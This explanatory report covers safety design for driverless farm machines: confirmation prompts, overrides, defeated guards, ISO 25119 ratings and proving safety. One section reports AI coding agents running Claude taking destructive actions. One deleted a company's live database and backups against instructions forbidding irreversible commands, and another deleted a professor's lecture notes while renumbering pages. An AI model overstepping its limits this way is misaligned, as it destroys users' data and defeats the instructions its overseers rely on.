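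Designers can also reserve confirmation prompts for acts that nobody can reverse. Many computers move a file to the trash without a prompt but require confirmation before emptying the trash. Likewise, a farmer could change a sprayer's route on the map without a prompt but would have to confirm the field and the product before spraying starts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends more independent review before acts that are harder to repair. MSDN Magazine (2018) suggests that software require a second person's approval for an expensive, irreversible act if there is time to get it.

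This approach depends on knowing which acts are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings of software tools with the tools' existing labels, and the two disagreed for 118 of 481 tools, about a quarter. In any of these cases, either the rating or the label could be wrong. Undo is also uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a way to reverse an agent's changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse effects outside the agent's memory, such as a payment, were even rarer.

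### When confirmation gets in the way of recovery

A supervisor's stop button should be somewhere that no prompt can cover, and ideally it should be a physical button. Suppose a supervisor is watching two tractors on a tablet, and a prompt about dust in front of one fills the screen just as a child runs towards the other. If the supervisor takes three seconds to clear the prompt and reach the stop button, the second tractor, moving at 3 metres a second, travels nine metres before it receives the command.

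A single fault can also set off several prompts. A lost connection might produce separate messages about the cameras, the position, the map and the implement. If six messages appear and each takes three seconds to dismiss, the supervisor spends 18 seconds clearing the screen before finding out what the tractor is doing. One message listing everything the fault affects would be quicker to deal with.

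If a corrective command needs approval, the harm continues in the meantime. Automatic steering avoids this because the driver can take over just by turning the wheel. The rules for remote supervisors are less clear. Under the Machinery Regulation, the supervisor's device may stop, start or move an autonomous machine only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. Read literally, this would prevent a remote stop after the cameras fail, when a supervisor may need it most. The regulation also requires the emergency stop to work at all times, so a manufacturer could avoid the problem with a remote emergency stop that doesn't depend on the cameras.

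The warfarin trial by Strom and colleagues is the clearest experimental evidence that blocking an urgent action can cause harm. The alert delayed treatment for four patients, about one for every 50 blocking alerts. Two of them had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's review board ended the trial after six months, according to Penn Medicine.

Such harm seems to be unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of the alerts improved prescribing and mentions this trial as an exception. Blocking an action is most dangerous when a delay can hurt somebody as badly as the error would.

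### A false alert that nobody could recall

Recovery from Hawaii's false missile alert of January 13, 2018 was slow even though people noticed the error almost at once. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer, who later said he had believed the threat was real, chose the template for a live alert. According to Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018), which includes a statement by staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the software then displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

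If the officer's account is true, he meant to send the alert, so this was a mistake rather than a slip, and the confirmation prompt matched his intention. The prompt also used the same words for drills and real alerts, and didn't show the text he was about to send.

The alert went out at 8:07, and by 8:08 the officer's own phone had sounded. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but could not remove the message from phones and televisions. People in Hawaii did not receive a correction through the same systems until 8:45.

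Getting approval caused little of that delay. Staff phoned the federal emergency agency to check which category of message to use, and they agreed on it within a minute of getting through. But staff didn't meet to discuss a correction until 8:27, and after the call they took another 14 minutes to write and send one. FCC staff mainly blamed the state agency's failure to prepare for a false alert.

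In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony for the FCC, McGinnis (2018) said that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one employee thought the threat was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency then began requiring two officers for every alert and wrote a correction in advance. But if the two-person rule also applies to corrections, an officer working alone can't send one. A farm could avoid this problem by requiring two people to approve a dangerous start while letting anyone stop every machine.

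### AI agents that deleted data

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026 while using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a login problem stopped the agent while it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly requested them.

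The volume held both the live database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's system carried it out without confirmation. The agent also had an access token, a kind of digital key, that worked outside the staging environment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. These details come largely from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who had some reason to emphasise his suppliers' failings.

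A permission limit would have been the best protection, because a token valid only for staging could not have deleted the live database. A backup stored elsewhere would have saved the data but not prevented the interruption. A prompt naming the live database might have worked if somebody had read it, but Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that anyone would have. The written instruction did not limit the agent's permissions, so the agent could disobey it and still delete the database.

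Railway later recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to more deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Two days is plenty of time for a customer to notice the loss of a live database, but may not be enough for an archive that nobody opens for months.

In the second case, on November 4, 2026, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages. Cross reports that the files were recoverable only because Dropbox, an online storage service, kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

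A permission limit would have helped less here than the saved versions, which protected the notes whether Claude deleted or overwrote them. A rule against deleting files would have prevented this loss, but an agent that renumbers pages has to be able to change them, so it could still have overwritten the notes. A prompt listing the files might have worked better than usual, because a request to delete lecture notes is surprising during a renumbering job.

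Farmers can protect maps, boundaries and machine settings by keeping earlier versions where neither the tractor nor its software can delete them, but these backups cannot undo spraying the tractor has already done.

### Choosing a protection

The best protection against a mistake depends on whether people can reverse the action, how often they perform it and how bad an error would be. If waiting would let the harm grow, the command should take effect at once, however often people use it.

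The hardest actions to make safe are frequent ones that could injure someone, such as a grain cart setting off dozens of times a day. An injury can't be undone, and a prompt before every trip would soon lose its effect. Most of the protection has to come from sensors, guards and low speeds, with a person deciding only when the sensor readings are unclear.

| Can people reverse it? | Harm if it is wrong | How often | Suitable protection | Farm example |
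|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Small | Often | Undo, without a prompt | Changing the working depth |
| Yes, if a copy exists | Serious | Rarely | Saved versions and a cancellable delay | Deleting a field boundary |
| Only until the machine acts on it | Moderate | Often | Preview, and an easy way to stop | Choosing a new route |
| No | Small | Often | Limits set in advance | Spraying single weeds |
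| No | Serious damage to crops or land | Rarely | Preview, and a prompt naming the field and product | Starting to spray a field |
| No | Injury or death | Rarely | Walk-around, prompt, alarm and slow first movement | First start of the day |
| No | Injury or death | Often | Sensors, guards and low speed, with a person deciding unclear cases | A grain cart setting off |
| Either | Grows with delay | Any | Immediate action, without a prompt | Emergency stop, or shutting off a sprayer |

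## Overrides and the user's freedom to decide

A guard or switch protects people only while it stays in place, and users often remove one that slows them down. Some machines have an override, which the maker provides so that users can temporarily suspend a protection. Without an override, users may defeat the protection, disabling it in a way the maker did not intend, such as by taping a switch shut. How much freedom a designer should give users depends largely on who would be hurt if they made a mistake.

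### Why people defeat protections

People remove or bypass safety devices mostly for practical reasons. A cover can hide the place where the crop is jamming, and unbolting it for every blockage takes time. False stops are a nuisance, as is a seat switch that cuts the engine whenever the driver leans out to look behind. Guards also break, and a farmer whose plastic PTO shield cracks during harvest may carry on without it and never replace it.

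In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with German accident insurers, Hofmann (2022) attributes most bypassing of safeguards to flaws in their design. Operators come to see a safeguard as harassment if it makes it harder to set up, clean or troubleshoot the machine.

Education about the danger of unshielded PTOs does not appear to make farmers much more willing to replace shields, according to *Tough to Tie Your Shoes While You're Walking*, a study based on interviews with New York farmers. Northeast Center, a farm safety organisation, reports that a publicity campaign for shields failed, but that face-to-face conversations between farmers and its safety staff have worked better.

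### How often protections are missing

*The Condition of Agricultural Driveline System Shielding*, an older American study, reports damaged or missing shielding on 40.1% of the shafts that drive implements, based on inspections of 1,309 machines. The Northeast Center found that almost half of more than 1,500 power take-off-driven implements on New York farms lacked proper shielding.

Farmers themselves report much better shielding. In a New York phone survey described by I-CASH (2023), Iowa's farm safety centre, 72.5% of farms reported shields on all their implements, and the average farm reported shields on 90.2% of its implements. Farmers may count a cracked or partial shield that an inspector would reject, so these surveys probably understate the problem. Inspectors can see that a shield is missing, but not whether somebody removed it on purpose.

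The best-known figures on deliberately bypassing protective devices come from German industry. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied metalworking firms for the country's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*; the full report is available from the insurers' association, DGUV. In one of the study's two questionnaires, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated on average that almost 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action.

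Inspectors completed the other questionnaire for 202 cases in which they found a defeated protection on a routine visit or were told about one. When asked what they gained by defeating the protection, 23% of operators mentioned faster work, 12% a view of the process and 8% quicker fault clearance. For 30% to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated a protection for automatic running or setting up, they had no safe way to do the job with the protection working.

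Defeating a protection took about 12 minutes on average. If a guard adds four minutes to clearing each blockage, a worker who defeats it recovers those 12 minutes after three blockages. Of workers who had defeated a protection for a particular task, 69% did not restore it for automatic running. About 5% of operators did not know that a protection on their machine had been defeated.

The 37% figure is an average of opinions rather than a count. Inspectors also notice a missing switch more easily than altered software, and the researchers promised firms anonymity, so they could not check how typical the sample was. The study is good evidence that people commonly defeat protections that get in the way, but it covered fixed machines in factories, so its figure cannot be used as a rate for tractors.

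DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. In wood and metal firms, the estimate was 39.6%. This can't be compared directly with the 2006 figure, because the earlier study counted protective devices rather than machines. If a machine had two devices and workers defeated each independently 37% of the time, 60% of machines would have at least one defeated device. Defeating safeguards may therefore have become less common, as 57% of respondents believed, even though the percentage has not fallen.

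Small firms did worse than large ones, with an estimated 37.1% of machines compared with 23.1%. Most farms are small businesses, often with no safety specialist, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### The reverse override on ride-on mowers

Ride-on mowers show what can happen when makers provide an override. In 1999, CPSC said that these mowers ran over more than 800 young American children a year. In a typical back-over, a child under five runs up behind a parent or grandparent mowing. The driver doesn't hear or see the child and shifts into reverse with the blades turning.

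*Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* (Ren, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2017) estimates that hospitals treated 1,641 children for back-over injuries in those 25 years, or about 66 a year. The total has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1,019 to 2,263. The estimate is lower than CPSC's partly because it leaves out children hit by a mower moving forward.

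In 2003 the mower industry adopted a voluntary standard for mowers made after September 1, 2004. It requires the blades to disengage when the driver shifts into reverse, but it exempts some types, including mowers that can turn on the spot. It also lets makers add an override switch, and most do. Ren and colleagues criticise the switch's usual position in front of the driver, who can press it without looking behind.

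According to FairWarning's *Children Who Bear The Brunt Of Lawnmower Backover Accidents* (2019), the manufacturer MTD introduced mowers in 1982 that could not cut in reverse and had no override, and said it had no back-over accidents for the next two decades. It began adding overrides in 2005 to satisfy customers. MTD says it has seen no discernible increase in accidents since then, but also that it does not know how many occur, so its account cannot show whether the override made its mowers more dangerous.

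The evidence on the standard's effect is poor. A Deere engineer testified that the company had never evaluated whether its version reduced accidents. Ren and colleagues found that the rate of all mower injuries among children fell by 60% between 1990 and 2014. However, those injuries include burns and injuries from flying stones, and there were too few back-overs to analyze in detail.

Back-overs continue. FairWarning found 133 cases since 2004 in court records, news reports and interviews. Eight were fatal. In *Riding Mowers*, a letter from CPSC staff to the industry, Newens (2021) counts almost 200 reported run-overs and back-overs between 2011 and 2021.

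*Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* (Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing what part the override plays. The researchers collected reports on 140 injured children through Facebook pages for affected families. The mower was reversing in 77% of the bystander injuries where the direction of travel was known. Respondents volunteered that the mower had no protection against mowing in reverse in nine back-over cases, and that somebody had deactivated it in eight. Because they weren't asked about this, the number of other cases is unknown. Families of badly injured children were also more likely to take part. The eight cases show that switching the protection off can end in serious injury, but not how often it does.

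A long-running Oregon lawsuit concerns one such injury. In 2006 a father pressed the override and looked over his right shoulder while his two-year-old daughter approached from the left, according to Courthouse News. She lost a leg. In 2018 a jury awarded $12.25 million and held Deere 78% responsible. The Oregon Court of Appeals overturned that verdict in *Purdy v. Deere & Co./Norton* (2021) because of errors in the jury instructions, and ordered a new trial. Its decision, which the Oregon Supreme Court declined to review, left open whether the override was a defect.

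Ren and colleagues propose putting the switch behind the seat so that drivers have to turn round to press it. That would probably help, but this father looked back and still didn't see the child. A rear camera or sensor could cover both sides.

MTD defends the override as a conscious choice that saves mowing time without compromising safety. Stanley Black & Decker says some people may feel they need to reverse in parts of their yard, although it does not recommend mowing that way. But a driver who consciously chooses to mow in reverse may not know that a child is behind the mower. Like a confirmation prompt, the override button does little to prevent that mistake.

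### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

American drivers rejected a seat belt interlock that mainly protected them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how the road safety regulator first accepted a buzzer and a light, which drivers defeated by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. From August 1973, the regulator required a stricter system on all 1974 models. The car would start only if the driver sat down first and then fastened the belt, so drivers could not idle the engine or creep along a driveway unbelted.

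The seat-belt interlock increased belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. A study in 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%, but belt use fell as more owners disconnected the system or found a way round it.

Complaints began almost immediately. Bobit (1973), editor of a trade magazine for company car fleets, wrote in October that the interlock had produced the most complaints since the front vent window disappeared. Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, admitted bypassing the interlock on her own car and cited a finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had done the same. The same share wore no belt in the 138-site survey, so she may have been quoting that result.

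Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reports that House members, impressed by angry letters from constituents, voted 339 to 49 against the requirement. On October 25, 1974, a White House memo, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), presented President Ford with a bill that prohibited mandatory interlocks and continuous buzzers. The bill became law two days later as part of Congress's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*.

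The regulator replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore seat belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. State laws and police enforcement later raised belt use far more, and by the early 2000s it had reached 75%.

Marist Poll notes that many drivers felt controlled by the seat belt interlock, and that only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time. The Transportation Research Board also blames the interlock's rushed introduction without adequate trials. People later accepted seat belt laws, which restrict the same freedom, and this suggests that habit, comfort and timing mattered as well as principle.

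The episode also shows that a protection can be useful even if many people defeat it, since the interlock roughly doubled belt use. But it was compulsory so briefly that a milder system that lasted longer could have achieved more. If sales were similar each year, raising belt use by 10 percentage points in ten model years of cars would protect more drivers than raising it by 31 points in one.

### Arguments for the user and for the protection

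The strongest practical argument for leaving the user a choice is local knowledge. A designer has to write one rule for thousands of fields, while the farmer knows that today's obstacle is a heap of straw. Designers do overlook ordinary tasks, since workers could not safely set up the German machines with the protection on. But local knowledge can be out of date within seconds, as it was for the father in Oregon.

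Another argument is that adults may take risks with their own bodies. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not just for that person's own good. Restricting people for their own good is called paternalism. Mill did allow a passer-by to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they presumably did not want to fall into the river. By that reasoning, a machine may stop a farmer long enough to make sure he knows about a danger, but should then let him accept it if only he is at risk.

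Even someone who believes in restricting users' choices for their own good has a reason to provide an override. Irritated users may otherwise bridge a safety switch permanently, which leaves people less safe than an override that restores the protection afterwards.

Bystanders and employees, however, have not agreed to the risk. A worker may know that a guard is missing but say nothing for fear of losing the job, which is hardly free consent. Others, like the 5% of German operators, don't know. Children can't consent, and Mill excluded them from his argument.

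People also misjudge rare dangers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the German inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from defeated protections at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Inspectors may exaggerate because accidents are part of their work, but operators have a strong reason to underestimate. Suppose that reaching past a missing guard causes an injury once in 10,000 times. Someone who has done it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never having been hurt, and will probably conclude that it is safe. Doing it 200 times a year for 30 years carries a 45% chance of at least one injury:

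1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.45

### Three farms

These arguments carry different weight depending on who is nearby:

| Argument | Farmer alone | Farmer with hired workers | Farm where children live |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer knows the place | Strong while nobody visits | Weaker, because workers move around | Weak, because children appear without warning |
| Adults may risk their own safety | Strong | Covers only the farmer | Covers only the adults |
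| Irritating protections get defeated | Favours an override | Favours an override that workers can see is on | Favours protections that don't slow the work |
| Others have not consented | Matters if somebody visits or borrows the machine | Strong | Strong |
| Children can't consent | Matters only if they visit | Matters if workers bring them | Usually decisive |
| People misjudge rare dangers | Justifies a warning | Justifies limits on the override | Justifies strict limits |

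A farmer who works alone and removes a PTO shield mostly endangers himself. His family would also suffer if he died, but the same is true of many risks that adults are free to take. The argument for letting him decide fails if he lends the implement to a neighbour or sells it without the shield.

When a farm has hired workers, the farmer's attitude to safeguards affects them too. In DGUV's later survey, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards in firms where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The share reporting an accident caused by defeat was 36.8%, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because managers are more likely to know about defeats where there are many. A fair rule would let workers add protection, for instance by locking a machine off, but would not let the farmer remove protection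 on their behalf.

On farms where children live, it is hard to defend overriding a mower's or tractor's person detection on grounds of freedom, because the override saves only a little time and a child could be injured. Jennissen and colleagues found that 73% of the children injured as bystanders had previously been given a ride on a mower, which may have taught them to run towards it. A farmer could still reasonably override a depth sensor or another device that has nothing to do with people.

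The freedom to risk one's own safety does little to justify letting a farmer switch off a driverless tractor's person detection, even on a farm without workers or children. A driver who disables a seat switch sits next to the danger, but a farmer using a driverless tractor may be half a mile away, so the person most likely to be hurt is somebody else.

### Overrides with limits

A designer can let users override a safeguard while limiting how long the override lasts, how fast the machine moves during it, who can use it or whether they can hide its use.

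**Expiry** restores a protection that people often fail to turn back on. If a farmer needs an override for ten minutes but leaves it on for a ten-hour day, people are exposed for 60 times as long as necessary. Some mowers cancel the reverse override as soon as the driver shifts forward, which Ren and colleagues consider the safest design. On the MTD systems described in Lawn & Landscape's *MTD, CPSC Remind Mower Operators to 'Think First, Then Reverse'*, the driver turns a key and presses a button to start the override, which lasts until the driver turns the key back or stops the engine. Cancelling after every reversal has a drawback, because a driver who reverses 30 times an hour will soon press the button out of habit.

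A low-speed limit suits a machine with a faulty sensor. At 0.3 metres a second, a tractor would take about 44 minutes to return to a yard 800 metres away. At 1.1 metres a second, it would take 12 minutes and could still stop within a metre with good brakes. The slower limit is safer in theory but gives the farmer more reason to bypass it. The override should also keep blades and the power take-off (PTO) off unless the task needs them. For the 1974 cars with seat-belt interlocks, a low-speed exemption would have let drivers move around a driveway unbelted and might have prevented some of the complaints.

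**A key** keeps children and untrained workers from using the override, if the farmer doesn't leave it in the switch. It also makes one person responsible for the decision to override. It doesn't protect against that person's misjudgement, and on a family farm everybody may know where the key is kept.

A log records who used the override, when and for how long. It doesn't stop the machine, and it will do little to deter a farmer who is the only person to read it. An employer can use it to find a worker who regularly bypasses a guard, or to discover that the guard makes the job impossible. If hundreds of users override the same sensor during the same task, the maker has good evidence that the design needs changing.

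If a grain cart's camera fails, a sensible override would need a key, work only at low speed and expire after one trip. The emergency stop should have no override, since keeping it available takes away nothing a user could reasonably want.

### Who controls the override

Logs and software locks also give the maker power over the farmer. A maker that holds the log could use it to refuse a warranty claim or to blame the farmer in court. If only a dealer can clear a fault or approve a replacement sensor, the farmer may lose a day of good harvest weather waiting for the dealer. A software update could remove an override that the machine had when the farmer bought it.

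Farmers already have similar complaints about repairs. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that it unlawfully restricted farmers' ability to repair their own equipment by making its full repair software available only to dealers. Deere denied breaking the law.

Manufacturers reply that anyone who can change the software can also switch off its protections, putting bystanders and later owners at risk. In its 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, Deere accordingly promised farmers better access to repair tools but not the ability to override safety features. Manufacturers also point to their liability. The Oregon jury held Deere mostly responsible for an injury that happened after the user pressed an override. The verdict did not stand, but it shows why a manufacturer might want to lock its software tightly and keep a detailed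 log.

The makers' argument is convincing for the software that detects people or stops the machine in an emergency. It is much weaker for reading fault codes or replacing a broken camera, because a repair restores the protection. A farmer who can't fix a broken camera has more reason to find a way to run the machine without it.

Giving the manufacturer control doesn't guarantee that protections stay on, either. In 19 of the 202 German cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the firm how to defeat the protection, and in ten, a means of defeating it, such as a code or a key, came with the machine. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had known manufacturers' staff to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing machines.

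Makers could answer much of the objection by storing the log on the machine, letting the farmer read all of it, and requiring the farmer's consent or a legal order before anyone else can read it. They could also let farmers replace a sensor themselves, with a built-in test that keeps the machine at low speed until the new sensor works.

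## How a maker can show that the protection works

Manufacturers have good reason to keep control of the software that detects people, but they also have to show that it works. For control systems, this task is called functional safety. The systems must fail rarely enough for the risk they control, and must enter a safe state when they do fail. The main functional safety standard for farm machinery is ISO 25119, which is separate from ISO 18497 and its obstacle tests.

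### Rating a failure

Engineers begin with a possible failure, such as a tractor that moves off without a command, and rate it on three scales. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2019) defines them like this:

- **Severity** runs from S0, where only property suffers, to S3, where the victim may die or be severely disabled.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often, or for how long, somebody is in a position to get hurt. E4 means almost every operation, or at least 10% of operating time.
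- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether people can avoid the harm once the failure has happened. At C1 they avoid it more than 99% of the time and at C2 more than 90%. At C3 they generally can't.

Together, the ratings determine the required performance level, from a (least strict) to e (strictest). If the risk is low enough, ordinary quality management is sufficient.

Suppose a 15-tonne tractor is idling while a worker picks up a stone one metre in front of it. A control fault engages the drive, and the tractor accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. It could easily kill the worker, so the severity is S3. The worker is in front of the tractor for perhaps five minutes in a ten-hour day, or 0.8% of the time, which rates only E2 for exposure by duration. But if the worker steps in front of it on almost every job, the rating by frequency is E4, and ISO requires the higher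 rating when both methods fit.

With a driver in the seat, the worker has a good chance of avoiding harm. A driver who brakes after 0.75 seconds stops the tractor within about 40 cm, assuming the brakes still work and slow it at 3 m/s². Some drivers will be looking at a phone, so C2 seems a fair rating.

With nobody aboard, the worker has to get out of the way. Reacting takes 0.75 seconds and walking 1.5 metres to the side takes another 0.9 seconds, but the tractor arrives after 1.4 seconds, so the rating is C3. A remote supervisor can't change that, since Ezeagba's participants needed about 2.5 seconds just to acknowledge a warning.

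| | Driver in the seat | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C2, because the driver can usually brake in time | C3, because the worker usually can't escape |

The driverless tractor has the highest rating on all three scales, so its controls have to meet level e. Suppose one failure in ten injures somebody when a driver is aboard, and nearly every failure does when there is no driver. Failures of the driverless tractor then have to be about ten times rarer for the worker to face the same risk.

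Cars have a similar system under ISO 26262, where engineers can add up the three numbers. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, and a total of 9 requires the next level down. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 in a highly automated car, because the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

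A manufacturer can't lower the controllability rating by arguing that the tractor's cameras would detect the worker. ISO lets engineers count only what people can do after the failure, not protective measures in the control system itself. The cameras are a separate safety function, and removing the driver raises the requirement for them too, because the driver of a manned tractor may notice someone in front of it whom a camera misses.

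This helps explain why *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (KAN, 2025) considers the safety level of current assistance systems insufficient for detecting people around driverless machines. KAN is a German commission that brings together employers, employees, government and accident insurers. Current assistance systems are optional aids for an operator, so their designers could assume that the operator was also watching.

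The ratings depend a good deal on judgement. ISO doesn't set levels for particular machines, so the manufacturer decides unless a more specific standard does. A company that assumes people will rarely enter the field could rate exposure at E1, which would give it a much easier target. A light robot may deserve a lower severity rating, but John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that its maker should still have to show this in a documented assessment. His paper *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* recommends including dealers, service staff and operators in that assessment. They are more likely than the design team to know how often people stand in front of the tractor.

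### Designing to the level

Engineers can reach a required level through several combinations of structure, reliable parts, fault detection and careful software development. For example, if a drive controller fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, 10,000 tractors will have about 100 dangerous failures a year. If self-checks detect 90% of these and stop the tractor in time, about ten a year remain.

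A second controller that must also permit the tractor to move can remove most of those ten, provided the two controllers don't fail together. Water in a shared connector could disable both, an example of what engineers call a common-cause failure.

Level e is particularly hard for sensors to reach. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) looked for levels suitable for a field robot in a standard for personal care robots, and found e for collision avoidance and protective stops and d for the emergency stop. According to that standard, however, sensing may not be able to reach e, in which case designers must reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

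### When nothing is broken

The software that recognises people in pictures is usually a neural network, which engineers train on many labelled images instead of writing rules for it. The network can label a crouching man as a rock even when the camera, cable and computer all work perfectly. Replacing parts would not fix this error, and a second computer running the same network would make it too, as would every other tractor with that version of the software.

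ISO 25119 deals poorly with how well safety electronics do their job when they are working normally. Its first edition, *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2010), explicitly left out this "nominal performance level". The 2019 edition covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour", as does the committee draft for a new first part of the standard.

ISO 25119 covers systematic failures, such as a programming error that affects every copy, and one could argue that a wrong label is also a malfunction of this kind. Engineers prevent programming errors by writing down exactly what the program must do and checking each part against that description. They can't prevent wrong labels this way because nobody can write down what every person in a crop looks like to a camera, which is why engineers train a network instead.

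The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design itself is inadequate. More generally, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that machine-learning software in safety-critical systems needs new standards, regulations and test methods.

Ingibergsson and his co-authors suggested using field tests to show how well the software detects people, and functional safety to cover whether the camera and software are working. They tried two automatic checks on a stereo camera made for farm machines. The first checked that the picture contained a reasonable range of brightness, and the second checked that the software could find a white square with a black cross at a known place in the camera's view.

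The checks caught a fully covered lens but passed pictures from partly covered ones, so a splash of mud could hide a person without setting off either check. Even a perfect check of this kind would confirm only that the camera is producing good pictures, not that the software recognises a child in them.

### A simpler sensor and narrower conditions

A manufacturer can avoid relying on the classifier by adding a lidar or radar that stops the tractor for any solid object in the hazard zone, whether it is a person or a rock. Engineers can then check that sensor against a short specification, such as a minimum object size, a distance and a reaction time.

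A simple sensor causes more false stops, so it suits a tractor tilling bare stubble much better than one working between rows of maize. If designers let the classifier overrule the sensor to avoid those stops, safety depends on the classifier again.

Manufacturers can also limit the conditions in which the machine may work. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. The German research institute Fraunhofer IVI (2024) ruled out operating its swarm of field machines in poor visibility, heavy rain or snow. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for describing the operational design domain of farm machines.

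Limiting the conditions in which a tractor may work makes testing more manageable, because the maker doesn't have to prove that it detects people in fog if it never works in fog. But the tractor then has to detect when fog arrives, and the farmer loses working hours. "No people in the field" is the most tempting condition and the least reliable, because, as KAN points out, the public can generally enter the danger zones of these machines.

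### The safety argument

A maker that combines several protections needs to explain why they are enough together. Engineers do this with a safety case, also known as an assurance case. It starts from a broad claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a tillage tractor, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| It detects people in time | Trials with dummies and volunteers | Did any of them lie down? |
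| It stops before reaching them | Braking tests | With the heaviest implement, downhill? |
| It stays still without a command | Fault analysis of the drive controls | Could one fault affect both controllers? |
| It stops working in thick dust | Tests of the dust check | What if only one lens is dirty? |

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes using assurance cases to audit systems that use AI. The *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) include a preliminary safety case for an autonomous combine harvester. Its developers identified hazards with help from an engineer at the machinery maker AGCO, then worked backwards to causes such as an obscured camera or a weakened lidar. They proposed to gather evidence by simulating the sensors, the vehicle's movement and the software together.

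Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but the results are only as good as the model of conditions such as a dirty lens. The manufacturer writes its own safety case and picks the evidence. The main advantage of a safety case over a set of test reports is that an outsider can more easily find missing evidence. For instance, KAN wants test dummies to represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying, so an outsider could see that a safety case based only on standing adults falls short.

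KAN also wants the assessment to cover the tractor and implement together. If the tractor's safety system detects that the combination is unsafe, it should keep the tractor from moving off. Parts from different suppliers raise a similar problem. Yancy Yap, a Californian safety engineer, said at a meeting reported by Agri-Pulse that regulators would have to consider how separately tested cameras and lidars work together.

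### Why injury-free hours prove so little

The most obvious evidence of safety is a long record without a death, but the record has to be extremely long. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%. That gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing a rate of one death per 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a death. If one death occurs, the total needed rises to about 47 million hours.

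One death per 10 million hours is not a demanding target. Full-time farmers and managers in the United States die at work at a rate of 19.4 per 100,000 a year, or one per 10.3 million hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. A driverless tractor's rate should be much lower, because that figure includes every cause of death at work and a driverless tractor has no driver at risk.

Driverless tractors are said to have farmed a million acres in spring 2026, but that would provide only a small part of the evidence. A 12-metre cultivator moving at 2.5 metres a second works 10.8 hectares an hour, so it would cover that area in about 37,000 hours. At that rate, collecting 30 million hours would take 800 seasons. Narrower machines would need more hours to cover the same area, but even ten times as many hours a season would take 80 years to reach the total. By then the manufacturer would have changed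 the software many times, and results from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

Operating hours are also the wrong measure, because they don't show how often the machine encountered people. A tractor that works for 10,000 hours in fenced, empty fields has had no chance to hit anybody, so its record is no evidence of how it would respond to a child.

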